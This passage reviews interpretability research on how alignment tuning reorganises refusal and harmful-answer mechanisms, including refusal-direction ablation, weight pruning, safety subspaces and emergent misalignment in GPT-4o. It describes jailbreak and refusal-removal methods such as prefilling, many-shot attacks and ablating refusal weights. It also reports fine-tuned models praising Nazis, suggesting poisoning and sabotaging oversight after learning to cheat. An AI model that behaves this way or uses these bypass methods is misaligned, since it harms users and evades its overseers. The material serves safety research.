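Refusal is a harder test, because chat models refuse far more often than base models. Galichin and colleagues computed the refusal direction of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by subtracting mean activations, as in earlier work. They picked the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and searched for the weighted sum of their directions that was closest to the refusal direction. They repeated this with the 64 latents whose activity rose most in the base model. Only 5 latents appeared in both sets.

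| Latents chosen by activity in | Cosine with refusal direction | Safety score after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 0.1 | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 0.7 | under 5% |

The safety score is the share of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judges safe, and it was 1.0 before ablation. Ablating the direction rebuilt from the chat set lowered the score about as much as ablating the true refusal direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning produced refusal by giving existing features a new role.

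With a cosine of 0.51, the sum accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26). The match is still much closer than chance would produce, because Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions and the best sum of 64 random directions would typically reach a cosine of only about √(64/2304) = 0.17.

The missing part may be a direction that tuning created, or one that the base model already had but the SAE, trained on web text, did not learn. The second explanation fits the earlier evidence that SAEs tend to miss refusal unless their training data includes chats. Old latents outside the top 64 might also account for some of the missing part. Fitting the same direction with latents from an SAE trained on the chat model would help separate these explanations. If that fit also stopped near 0.5, the shortfall would probably be due more to the SAEs than to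 tuning.

Ablating the rebuilt direction nearly eliminated refusal, which is odd because its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.51. If an activation lay exactly along the refusal direction, this ablation would reduce its component along that direction by only 26%. The model may refuse only above some threshold, or the part of the rebuilt direction that does not match may also contribute to refusal. The second explanation would agree with evidence that refusal has several directions.

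The overlap between the two sets of latents may also be small partly because they were measured at different tokens. Galichin and colleagues measured the chat model at the last template token and the base model at an ordinary line break after the request.

### When the same feature fires at different times

The tied crosscoder handles shifted triggers directly. It arranges latents in groups of three, which share one pair of directions b and c but have separate strengths:

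h_base ≈ sum of (f_shared + f_base) × b

h_chat ≈ sum of (f_shared + f_chat) × c

A concept can now fire in both models or in either one alone, without needing a second entry that looks exclusive to one model. In Gemma 2 2B, one group contained a chat latent that fired when the assistant refused a request and a base latent that fired on refusals in question-and-answer exchanges in pretraining text. Another group linked the assistant's refusals to legal and medical disclaimers on the web. These examples of reuse suggest where a chat model's refusals might come from.

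The tied crosscoder revealed no latent that was entirely new in the chat model. This is partly a result of its loss, which penalises firing a latent in only one model twice as much and so pushes the crosscoder towards merging concepts.

The developer hypothesizes that a feature fires at different times after tuning because tuning changes which features go together. On the web, people answer some dangerous questions and refuse some harmless ones, so harm and refusal should be only loosely connected in a base model. A small experiment on Gemma 2 9B tested this with separate SAEs for the base and chat versions. One set contained the latents that were more active on prompts that invite the continuation "I cannot" than on prompts that invite "Yes", and the other contained those more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The number of latents in both sets, divided by the number in either,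 was 0.19 in the base model and 0.39 in the chat model.

We would expect this pattern if tuning taught the model to connect harm with refusal. Most of the latents are still unshared, which is consistent with the separate harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models. The evidence is thin because the "I cannot" comparison used only 84 prompts of each kind, the two SAEs may divide concepts differently, and no intervention tested whether the shared latents cause refusals.

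### Facts and truth carry over better than refusal

Du and colleagues compared models without a learned dictionary, which avoids the artefacts of crosscoders. To find where models process facts, they patched single activations from true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into matching false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and measured how much this raised log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information is. In Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and chat models correlated above 0.98 on all seven datasets. The maps are coarse because they locate information only by layer and token. Du and colleagues also set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing them.

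Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but those copied the other way often failed. The tuned model can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed some that the base model cannot use, even though tuning seems hardly to have changed its ability to handle facts.

Truthfulness transferred in a similar way. Probes trained on the base model classified true and false statements in the chat model's activations about as accurately as probes trained on the chat model. Their accuracy differed by between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better. Steering with the base model's direction was as effective as steering with the chat model's.

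The base model's refusal direction, by contrast, had little effect in the final chat model. When Du and colleagues added it to activations for harmless requests, it caused refusals 59% of the time in the base model, 85% in a version tuned only with supervised examples, and 8% in the chat model. Ablating it in the chat model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%. The most likely reason is the low cosine similarity between the two models' refusal directions. But Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so the base model's direction may have been too short to have much effect in a model with larger activations.

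The supervised version is Tulu 3 SFT, which another developer tuned from the same base model as Meta's chat model. Its refusal direction still made Meta's model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and ablating that direction in Meta's model cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. If each model had developed refusal from scratch during tuning, a direction from one would probably not work in the other. Both tuning runs seem to have built on something in the base model, although the base model's own refusal direction does not capture it.

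### Old features in new uses, or new features

These findings conflict less than the labels "chat-only" and "drifted" suggest. A weighted sum of old directions is itself a direction, so a crosscoder could give it its own chat-only latent. Minder's refusal latents may therefore be the same combinations that Galichin and colleagues describe as drifted features. Rebuilding a direction from old features is evidence of reuse only if a few features suffice, because a dictionary of 65,536 latents can rebuild practically any vector in 2,304 dimensions if the sum uses enough of them. For refusal, 64 old features account for a quarter of the direction but most of its effect under ablation, which favours reuse but doesn't exclude a new component.

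Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version. A half-replaced model already followed instructions, but early mixtures called themselves ChatGPT and said that OpenAI had trained them. The model identified itself as Google's Gemma only once the replacement reached somewhere between layers 20 and 25. The early mixtures apparently encoded that they were chatbots but, without the correct name, which had to come from tuning, filled in the likeliest one from web text, ChatGPT.

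The number of new features may also depend on the training method. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned the same base models on the same maths data, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. With both methods, the base and tuned models shared most features, but supervised tuning produced many more that looked exclusive to the tuned model. Some of these are probably artefacts like those Minder and colleagues found, because the study used an L1 penalty and compared the lengths of directions. The contrast between the methods is more credible than the counts, and it fits the finding that supervised tuning alters far more of the weights. It is unknown whether safety training behaves like maths training.

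Crosscoders can also miss small changes altogether. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow data, for example to hold a false belief or give harmful advice. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found a latent that controlled the new behaviour in at most about half of the models. A version that reserves latents for differences between the models before and after tuning found one in all ten, and found no differences between two identical copies of a model. Adding the latent for harmful advice to the model from before the narrow tuning made it misbehave too. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the capacity was already present but inactive, though steering alone cannot show that the earlier model ever used it.

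The latents most relevant to harmful patterns are the ones these studies examined least. A concept that tuning had removed should appear as a base-only latent, and the BatchTopK crosscoder found just five among 73,728. This is only weak evidence against wholesale removal in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, because the chat model's activations are generally larger, which shifts every latent's score away from the base-only end. A shared latent for insults would not show whether the chat model can still write them either, since recognising an insult in a user's message requires the same concept. Tuning could change the weights that turn the concept into an insulting reply without affecting the dictionary.

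## The weights that harmful answers depend on

Dictionaries of features describe what a model represents, but tuning may act mainly on the weights that turn those representations into replies. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, searched chat models for weights that harmful answers depend on and ordinary answers do not. They set those weights to zero, measured what the models could still do, and repeated the search in base models and at successive stages of one model's training.

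They conclude that alignment tuning concentrates the mechanism that produces harmful answers in a small set of weights and separates it from useful abilities. If they are right, this is reorganisation. The evidence is more direct than in the earlier cases but leaves room for other explanations.

### Scoring every weight

The method starts from a harmful request and an answer that complies with it. The loss

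L = −log p(answer | request)

is low when the model finds that answer likely. Each weight W in the network then gets the score

I = W × ∂L/∂W

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the weight by −W, so the loss changes by about −W × ∂L/∂W, which is −I. A negative score therefore means that removing the weight would raise the loss and make the harmful answer less likely. Jain and colleagues used much the same approximation to find the neurons that hid their models' old counting ability.

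Suppose two weights both equal 0.5 and have gradients of −0.2 and 0.2, so their scores are −0.1 and 0.1. Removing the first raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer less likely, whereas removing the second makes it more likely. Pruning methods have usually taken the absolute value of the score, which would rank the two weights equally. Orgad and colleagues kept the sign, so only the first weight would be a candidate for pruning.

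Many of the weights that a harmful answer needs also support grammar, facts and everything else. To protect these, the team computed a second score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers from a collection called Alpaca. Here they did use the absolute value, because a weight with a strong influence in either direction could matter to ordinary tasks. They then pruned

(top fraction q of the harmful ranking) − (top fraction p of the benign ranking)

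where the minus sign means leaving out any weight that appears in both. The protected group was 10 to 18 times as large as the group of candidates.

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard collection, and each model wrote its own harmful answers after the team disabled its refusals. The subtraction left about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to prune, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of the Llama model's 8 billion.

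### How far harmful answers fell

Chat models refuse most harmful requests even without pruning, so the team had to attack them to see what pruning had changed. The team scored the replies with StrongREJECT, a classifier that gives 0 to a refusal and up to 1 to a specific, useful answer. The table shows average scores before and after pruning under four attacks.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
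|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented exchanges in which the assistant complies | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 0.281 → 0.002 | not tested | not tested |

Pruned models also refuse more readily, so some of these falls may come from extra refusals rather than lost ability. In the most demanding test, the team therefore also removed the weights behind refusal and made the model continue from the opening words of a harmful answer, an attack known as prefilling. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that the team had not used to find the weights, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 at 14 billion parameters and 0.46 at 32 billion.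 Pruning weakened the ability to write harmful answers, but Llama and the larger Qwen model kept much of it.

The results were better on AdvBench requests set aside for choosing how much to prune. With refusal disabled, the best settings cut harmfulness on these requests by 82% to 95% and lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. The gap between the two collections suggests that the search missed some of the weights behind harmful answers.

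In a talk about the project, Orgad (2026) said that with prefilling alone, the pruned models usually go back to refusing harmful requests. When refusal is also disabled, some still start to refuse and get stuck in a loop, while others produce gibberish, though they remain coherent on other subjects. Orgad added that the team could not remove refusal completely without ruining the model, so even the most demanding test may not show whether a model has lost the ability to give harmful answers or is still refusing.

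The models' other abilities declined slightly. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading fell by four or five points.

### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

To test whether different harms depend on the same weights, the team scored weights using one kind of request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech. They first removed any request that belonged to both kinds, such as one for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for any one kind of harm substantially reduced the others. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with each other than with the set for trivia questions.

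Requests for malware and for racist jokes have little in common except that a chat model should refuse both. The shared weights might hold something like a general concept of harmful output, as Orgad and colleagues propose. Or they might do something more mundane, such as helping the model continue an answer that its training discourages. Both explanations predict the transfer between kinds of harm.

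A separate study, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), provides some support for the basic result. It describes a pruning method that ranks parameters without using gradients and also reduces unsafe output and vulnerability to jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one particular score for ranking parameters.

### Pruning other weights for comparison

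To test whether deleting tens of thousands of weights would impair harmful answers regardless of which weights were chosen, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights that matched the original set in magnitude and in number per component. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed noticeably.

They also spared the highest-ranked weights and pruned an equal number from just below them. This reduced harmful answers too, but by less than pruning the highest-ranked weights did, and the difference was largest in the Qwen models and under the strongest attacks. In Llama, it also did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but harmful answers also depend on some weights below the cutoff.

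In a further control, the team tested whether the method could isolate any ability it targeted. They scored weights using answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned the ones that factual recall needed most. Harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Pruning for harm had not caused a proportional loss of factual accuracy.

This comparison shows less than it seems to, because a useful harmful answer needs facts. A model that can no longer identify poisonous chemicals will score badly on a request for poison, so we would expect damage to factual knowledge to impair harmful answering too. Fairer comparisons would use abilities as narrow as harmful answering, such as writing sonnets or giving legal advice. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may separate just as cleanly.

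### Base models and stages of tuning

To study the effect of tuning, the team repeated the search on base models and their chat versions. For each model, they tried many pruning settings and recorded the largest fall in harmfulness for a given loss of trivia accuracy. A large fall with little loss of accuracy means that harmful answers depend on weights the model doesn't otherwise need. The table shows the largest falls with a loss of at most five percentage points. The last column applies only to models tuned to follow instructions.

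| Model | Fall in harmfulness, prefilling only | Fall with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 47.5% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 93.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, base | 93.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 18.3% | – |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 37.1% | – |
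| OLMo 3 7B, after mid-training | 46.4% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after long-context training | 70.4% | – |
| OLMo 3 7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The Llama results fit the team's account well. Before trivia accuracy had dropped by five points, pruning removed less than half of the harmfulness in the base model and nearly all of it in the chat model.

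Mistral shows why the last column matters. Its developer tuned it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Pruning seemed to work fairly well on the tuned version, but hardly any of the effect remained once the team disabled refusal. Learning to follow instructions, and to refuse occasionally, was apparently not enough to separate the weights behind harmful answers from the rest of the model.

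The OLMo checkpoints come from a single training history, so they make a cleaner comparison than models from different developers. After supervised fine-tuning, the separation still depended largely on refusal, and it went beyond refusal only from the DPO stage onwards. With refusal disabled and a loss of ten points allowed, the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints reached 94% and 96%, while the supervised checkpoint stayed at 39%.

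The difference in training objectives might explain this. When a rejected answer is harmful, DPO can act on the weights that make such answers likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains only on good answers. But each OLMo stage used different data and built on the earlier stages, so the cause could also be the data or the additional training. Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled training experiment could settle this, and they did not run one.

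The Qwen models fit less well, because their base versions separate almost as cleanly as their chat versions. These base models already refuse or warn in 40% to 48% of cases under prefilling, and the team suggests that the models' pretraining text included examples of aligned behaviour. This is plausible, but it means the Qwen models provide little evidence about the effect of tuning. In OLMo, too, much of the improvement under prefilling came before post-training began.

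Tuning could also increase separation without gathering existing mechanisms together. An aligned model can give a harmful answer only by overcoming whatever tuning added to prevent it. If some weights help the model do this, harmful answers will depend on them, ordinary answers will not, and a search like this one will find them. Pruning those weights would then make the model refuse more, as pruning usually did where separation was good. Across models, the fall in harmfulness under prefilling correlated with the rise in refusals (r = 0.66).

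On that account, tuning created a new dependence on these weights and may have left the original mechanisms largely unchanged. Pruning the same weights in the matching base model would help distinguish the two explanations. If those weights already contributed to harmful answers before tuning, pruning them should reduce harmful answers in the base model too.

### Writing harmful answers, refusing them and explaining them

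The team also used the pruned models to test whether producing harmful text and understanding harm depend on the same weights. They asked the models to explain why requests were harmful, and to label requests as harmful or harmless. The table compares the models before and after the harmful-answer weights were pruned, with every reply prefilled to get round refusal.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
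|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |

After pruning removed nearly all their ability to answer harmfully under this attack, both models could still explain and detect harm. Orgad and colleagues describe these abilities as largely intact, which is fair for Llama's explanations but generous for its labels, since the pruned model called almost a third of harmless requests harmful. Without prefilling, both pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, whereas before pruning Llama had refused half of them and Qwen 1%.

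Pruning different weights could impair either a model's ability to write harmful answers or its ability to refuse, while leaving the other working. Pruning the weights for harmful answers left refusal working. Pruning the weights that suppress harmful answers cut Llama's refusals from 85% to 6%, and its answers became harmful without any further attack. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as evidence that two abilities rely on different parts of the brain. It agrees with the separate signals that Zhao and colleagues found in activations.

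Recognising harm was harder to separate from refusal. After more aggressive pruning of its refusal weights, Qwen gave fluent but absurd explanations. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software on the grounds that "pirate software" was an ambiguous phrase. The team could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without wrecking its factual accuracy and coherence.

Refusal also appears to be more localised than the mechanism behind harmful answers. The team needed to prune only five to seven consecutive layers, or 11% to 16% of each model, to disable refusal as fully as pruning across the whole model did. For harmful answers, the smallest range that worked in Llama was half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was too few. So although harmful answers depend on very few weights, those weights are spread widely through the network.

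### What returns after pruning, and what else is lost

Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples partly restored their harmful answers. The team had expected this, because pruning deletes a route to the output but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. StrongREJECT often scored the restored answers almost as highly as those of unpruned models given the same fine-tuning, but many of the restored answers had the form of a harmful answer without much content. When asked for a tool to generate fake reviews, the unpruned Llama model wrote a full specification, which scored 0.95, while the pruned one gave a name and a one-sentence description, which scored 0.81.

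A second AI judge rated how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. Answers from the unpruned models had a median rating of 9 out of 10. Pruning lowered the ratings in all three models, so the 30 examples did not fully repair the pruned models. But without a comparison model that had never learned to write harmful answers, we cannot tell how much of the recovery was new learning and how much relied on parts of the model that pruning had missed.

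Pruning also worsened responses to harmless requests near subjects that models learn to refuse. The team wrote ordinary questions about personal finance, where some requests, such as those about insider trading, are harmful. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of the harmless questions, up from 2%. The Qwen models nearly always answered, but the 14-billion-parameter version now apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger one in 46%. Standard benchmarks had not revealed this side effect.

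Pruning can show that harmful answers need certain weights, but not that those weights are enough to produce them, so the word "mechanism" may suggest more than the results support. Orgad and colleagues present pruning as a way to investigate models, not as a finished defence. They also used a version of it to study emergent misalignment.

### Looking for a safety subspace

The earlier finding by Ponkshe and colleagues, that safety has no separable component, looks like the opposite conclusion. Their method works with whole directions instead of single weights. To find the main directions of the change that alignment made to each weight matrix, they used singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the change they account for. If the columns of U are the first k directions, then

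P = U Uᵀ

is a projection that keeps only what lies along them. The team applied P to the weight changes from further tuning on maths problems or harmful answers, and added the result back to the aligned model.

In Llama 2 7B, the full harmful update raised a harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the main alignment directions, half of the total, gave a score of 2.61, compared with 2.09 for a random half. Maths accuracy also rose, from 20% before fine-tuning to 26% with the same main directions, 25% with the random half and 30% with the full update.

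Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour of any kind. In Llama 2, however, their influence was somewhat uneven. The main directions carried 52% of the harmful update's effect, compared with 21% for the random half, while for maths the shares were 60% and 50%. The two scales are hard to compare, but the figures are consistent with some directions mattering more to harmfulness than to maths without being exclusive to it.

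To look for a safety subspace elsewhere, the team compared the main directions of different updates. With Q₁ and Q₂ holding k₁ and k₂ directions from two updates, they measured

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 when the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap there. All pairs overlapped more than chance would produce, but the strongest overlap was never between alignment and harmful fine-tuning. In Llama and Qwen models alike, it was often between the harmful update and the maths update.

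Part of that overlap may arise because the harmful and maths runs started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. However, when the team did its own safety tuning on base models, the safety update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one. The findings also held in a small Llama model the team tuned with DPO, so they do not depend on supervised safety training.

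### How both findings can be true

A direction in a weight matrix usually mixes many weights, so a small set of important weights may not show up as a direction. Suppose one column of a matrix is (3, 1, 1, 1), harmful answers need only the first weight, and ordinary answers need the other three. Pruning the first weight gives (0, 1, 1, 1), which stops the harmful answers and doesn't affect the ordinary ones. Projecting out the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), which only halves the first weight and flips the signs of the other three.

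Projecting out the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) would remove the harmful weight from this column. But a projection removes the same directions from every column, and the harmful weight in the next column may be in the third row. Removing weights scattered this way with a few shared directions is therefore impossible, although they are easy to prune one by one.

The two studies also examined different things. Orgad and colleagues pruned weights in a finished model, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues filtered the changes made by further training. Harmful answers may well depend on weights that alignment tuning hardly changed. The pruning method also excludes weights that ordinary tasks need, but nothing similar is excluded from the main alignment directions. A search for directions that harmful updates use but maths updates don't might have found more separation.

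The absence of a safety subspace does not conflict with the existence of a refusal direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that safety as a whole occupies a few directions that stay the same under further training and can be edited without affecting other abilities. They tested only linear subspaces, so their results do not rule out a more complicated structure.

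Model size may account for some of the remaining difference. In Qwen2.5, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from useful abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with a significant loss of those abilities. Separation was cleanest at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so repeating their tests on the larger Qwen models would show whether the overlap they found persists at sizes where pruning works well.

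## Misaligned persona features in GPT-4o and open models

The pruning experiments tested for harmful answers to harmful requests, but a harmful disposition would also show in replies to ordinary questions. In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed computer code could produce harmful replies to such questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI later linked it to features that GPT-4o had apparently learned in pretraining from the speech of villains and cynics.

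### Insecure code and its controls

The training set held 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole that neither mentions. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), GPT-4o tuned on this set praised Nazis and suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this tuning almost never did so. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to how widely the behaviour spread.

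The tuned model still turned down a request for a napalm recipe, so it had not simply stopped refusing. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, and those models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the tuned model did.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that helped narrow down the cause. One pairs the same requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on whether the assistant's behaviour implies bad intentions.

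Dubiński and colleagues later tested the educational control by wrapping the eight questions in text that resembled the educational prompts. GPT-4.1 models tuned on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while models tuned on secure code gave almost none. In GPT-4o, the rate after educational tuning was only 0.3%. At least in GPT-4.1, then, an innocent reason for the code confined the misalignment to contexts resembling the training data but did not fully prevent it.

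A simpler explanation is that bad fine-tuning strips away safety training. An online replication, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that the model loses the controls added after pretraining and returns to its default behaviour as a text predictor. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes the effect as an erosion of safety alignment. If they are right, we should find weakened restraints inside the model, but not necessarily a misaligned persona.

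### Bad advice in other subjects

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For a user who gets nosebleeds in the sauna, the subtly wrong answer recommends a daily aspirin to thin the blood.

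GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct answers. When a model trained on wrong advice about cars was asked for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers to 44 questions that another model judged to show malicious intent or promote illegal or unethical acts.

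They then repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. This model already scored 7% for misalignment before the fine-tuning, mostly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to troubled users, but it was not broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained model became after the same treatment. Losing the habit of refusal therefore can't fully explain the misalignment, because this model had never acquired much of one. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and the fine-tuning could have weakened that.

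Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. A grader rewarded wrong answers, so the model received only a score, with no examples of bad text to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the retrained model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or mentioned characters from well-known jailbreaks, such as AntiGPT.

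### Ranking two million latents

To look for such a representation, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using pretraining text. It has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any token. They then used it to read the chat model's activations before and after bad fine-tuning, and computed for each latent i

Δᵢ = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

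over the tokens of the evaluation prompts. The latents' numbers come from this ranking, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest average rise across nine misaligned models.

To see which latents affect behaviour, the team then steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 at every token. They first set the steering strength to 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried other strengths and kept the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Pushing up any of the ten latents that remained made the original model misaligned, and pushing it down made the misaligned models better behaved.

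Because the dictionary comes from the base model, it can only contain concepts that the base model's activations already expressed. A latent that becomes more active after bad fine-tuning is therefore a feature the base model already had, and the method would miss any feature that fine-tuning created. Using a single dictionary also avoids the artefacts that make shared crosscoder latents look exclusive to one model.

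### The toxic persona latent

Latent #10 had the strongest effect on misalignment in OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). In web text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. Examples include a transcript of German airmen laughing about attacks on civilians and a fan-fiction character who plots to force Harry Potter into marriage. When OpenAI steered GPT-4o with this latent, the model's answers resembled those of a comically evil character and included a wish for control over everyone's lives.

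In the chat model, the latent is most active on jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play a lawless character. Its peak activity separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with 0.93. The second figure suggests that the latent relates to a type of character rather than to harmful requests in general. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent.

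Several of the other nine latents concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of deliberately terrible advice. The latents produce different kinds of misbehaviour, so a misaligned model seems to be a blend of several bad characters. Adding the toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate, while adding a latent for satire produced factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more and gave more absurd answers.

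Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent lowered its loss on every training set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Training on bad car advice can therefore reduce the loss by strengthening this latent, without teaching the model anything specific about cars. But the latent is associated with a villainous character who also has views on women, money and world domination, so strengthening it brings out those views along with the bad advice. The persona selection model, a broader theory of tuning, builds on the same idea.

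The rise in latent #10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison, though the team had chosen the latent using many of the same models, which weakens this evidence. A better test mixed good and bad data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent had already risen substantially at 5% bad data. The early rise could reflect a tendency too weak to appear in the sampled answers, or a signal that has no effect on behaviour at that level.

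Another test supports the first possibility. GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tasks had a misalignment score of zero, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a comparison model that did not cheat. In separate tests, the cheating model was also more likely to sabotage oversight and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools needed to answer.

### Realignment with a few good examples

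Bad fine-tuning was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, which brought its misalignment score to almost zero with about 120 examples. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. Neither dataset covers Nazis, wishes or robbing banks, yet the model's answers to questions about them improved, so the bad training had evidently left much of its earlier alignment in place.

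It is less clear what happened to the bad behaviour. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still not back to their original levels after 180 training steps. The model realigned with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code. According to the paper's appendix, health advice lowered the toxic persona latent in the code-trained model, but not to its original level. The misalignment score had almost recovered by then, as we would expect if training on a different subject suppressed the persona without undoing the change that had strengthened it. But this is a single condition, and the latent's remaining activity might reflect the model's insecure code more than any wider malice.

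Ordinary questions can also fail to reveal remaining misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Its misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on standard questions, but was 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answer as a Python string, as if writing code. Misalignment depended on the subject in another experiment, where they trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

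Later training on good data worked better than mixing. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to only 0.41% of questions with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate was about a tenth of that. This result fits the definition of suppression, since the behaviour needs an unusual prompt to trigger it, but it also shows that enough good training can make the behaviour very rare even with the trigger.

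### The assistant persona latent

The first OpenAI study looked at latents whose activation rose after bad fine-tuning. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used the same dictionary to examine the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. It gives the clearest evidence that harmful and helpful patterns coexist in one model.

Many of the important latents whose activation fell relate to giving answers, advice or explanations. The one that fell most, latent #−1, responds to instructional web pages with a tone much like ChatGPT's. In conversations, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is the most active latent. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

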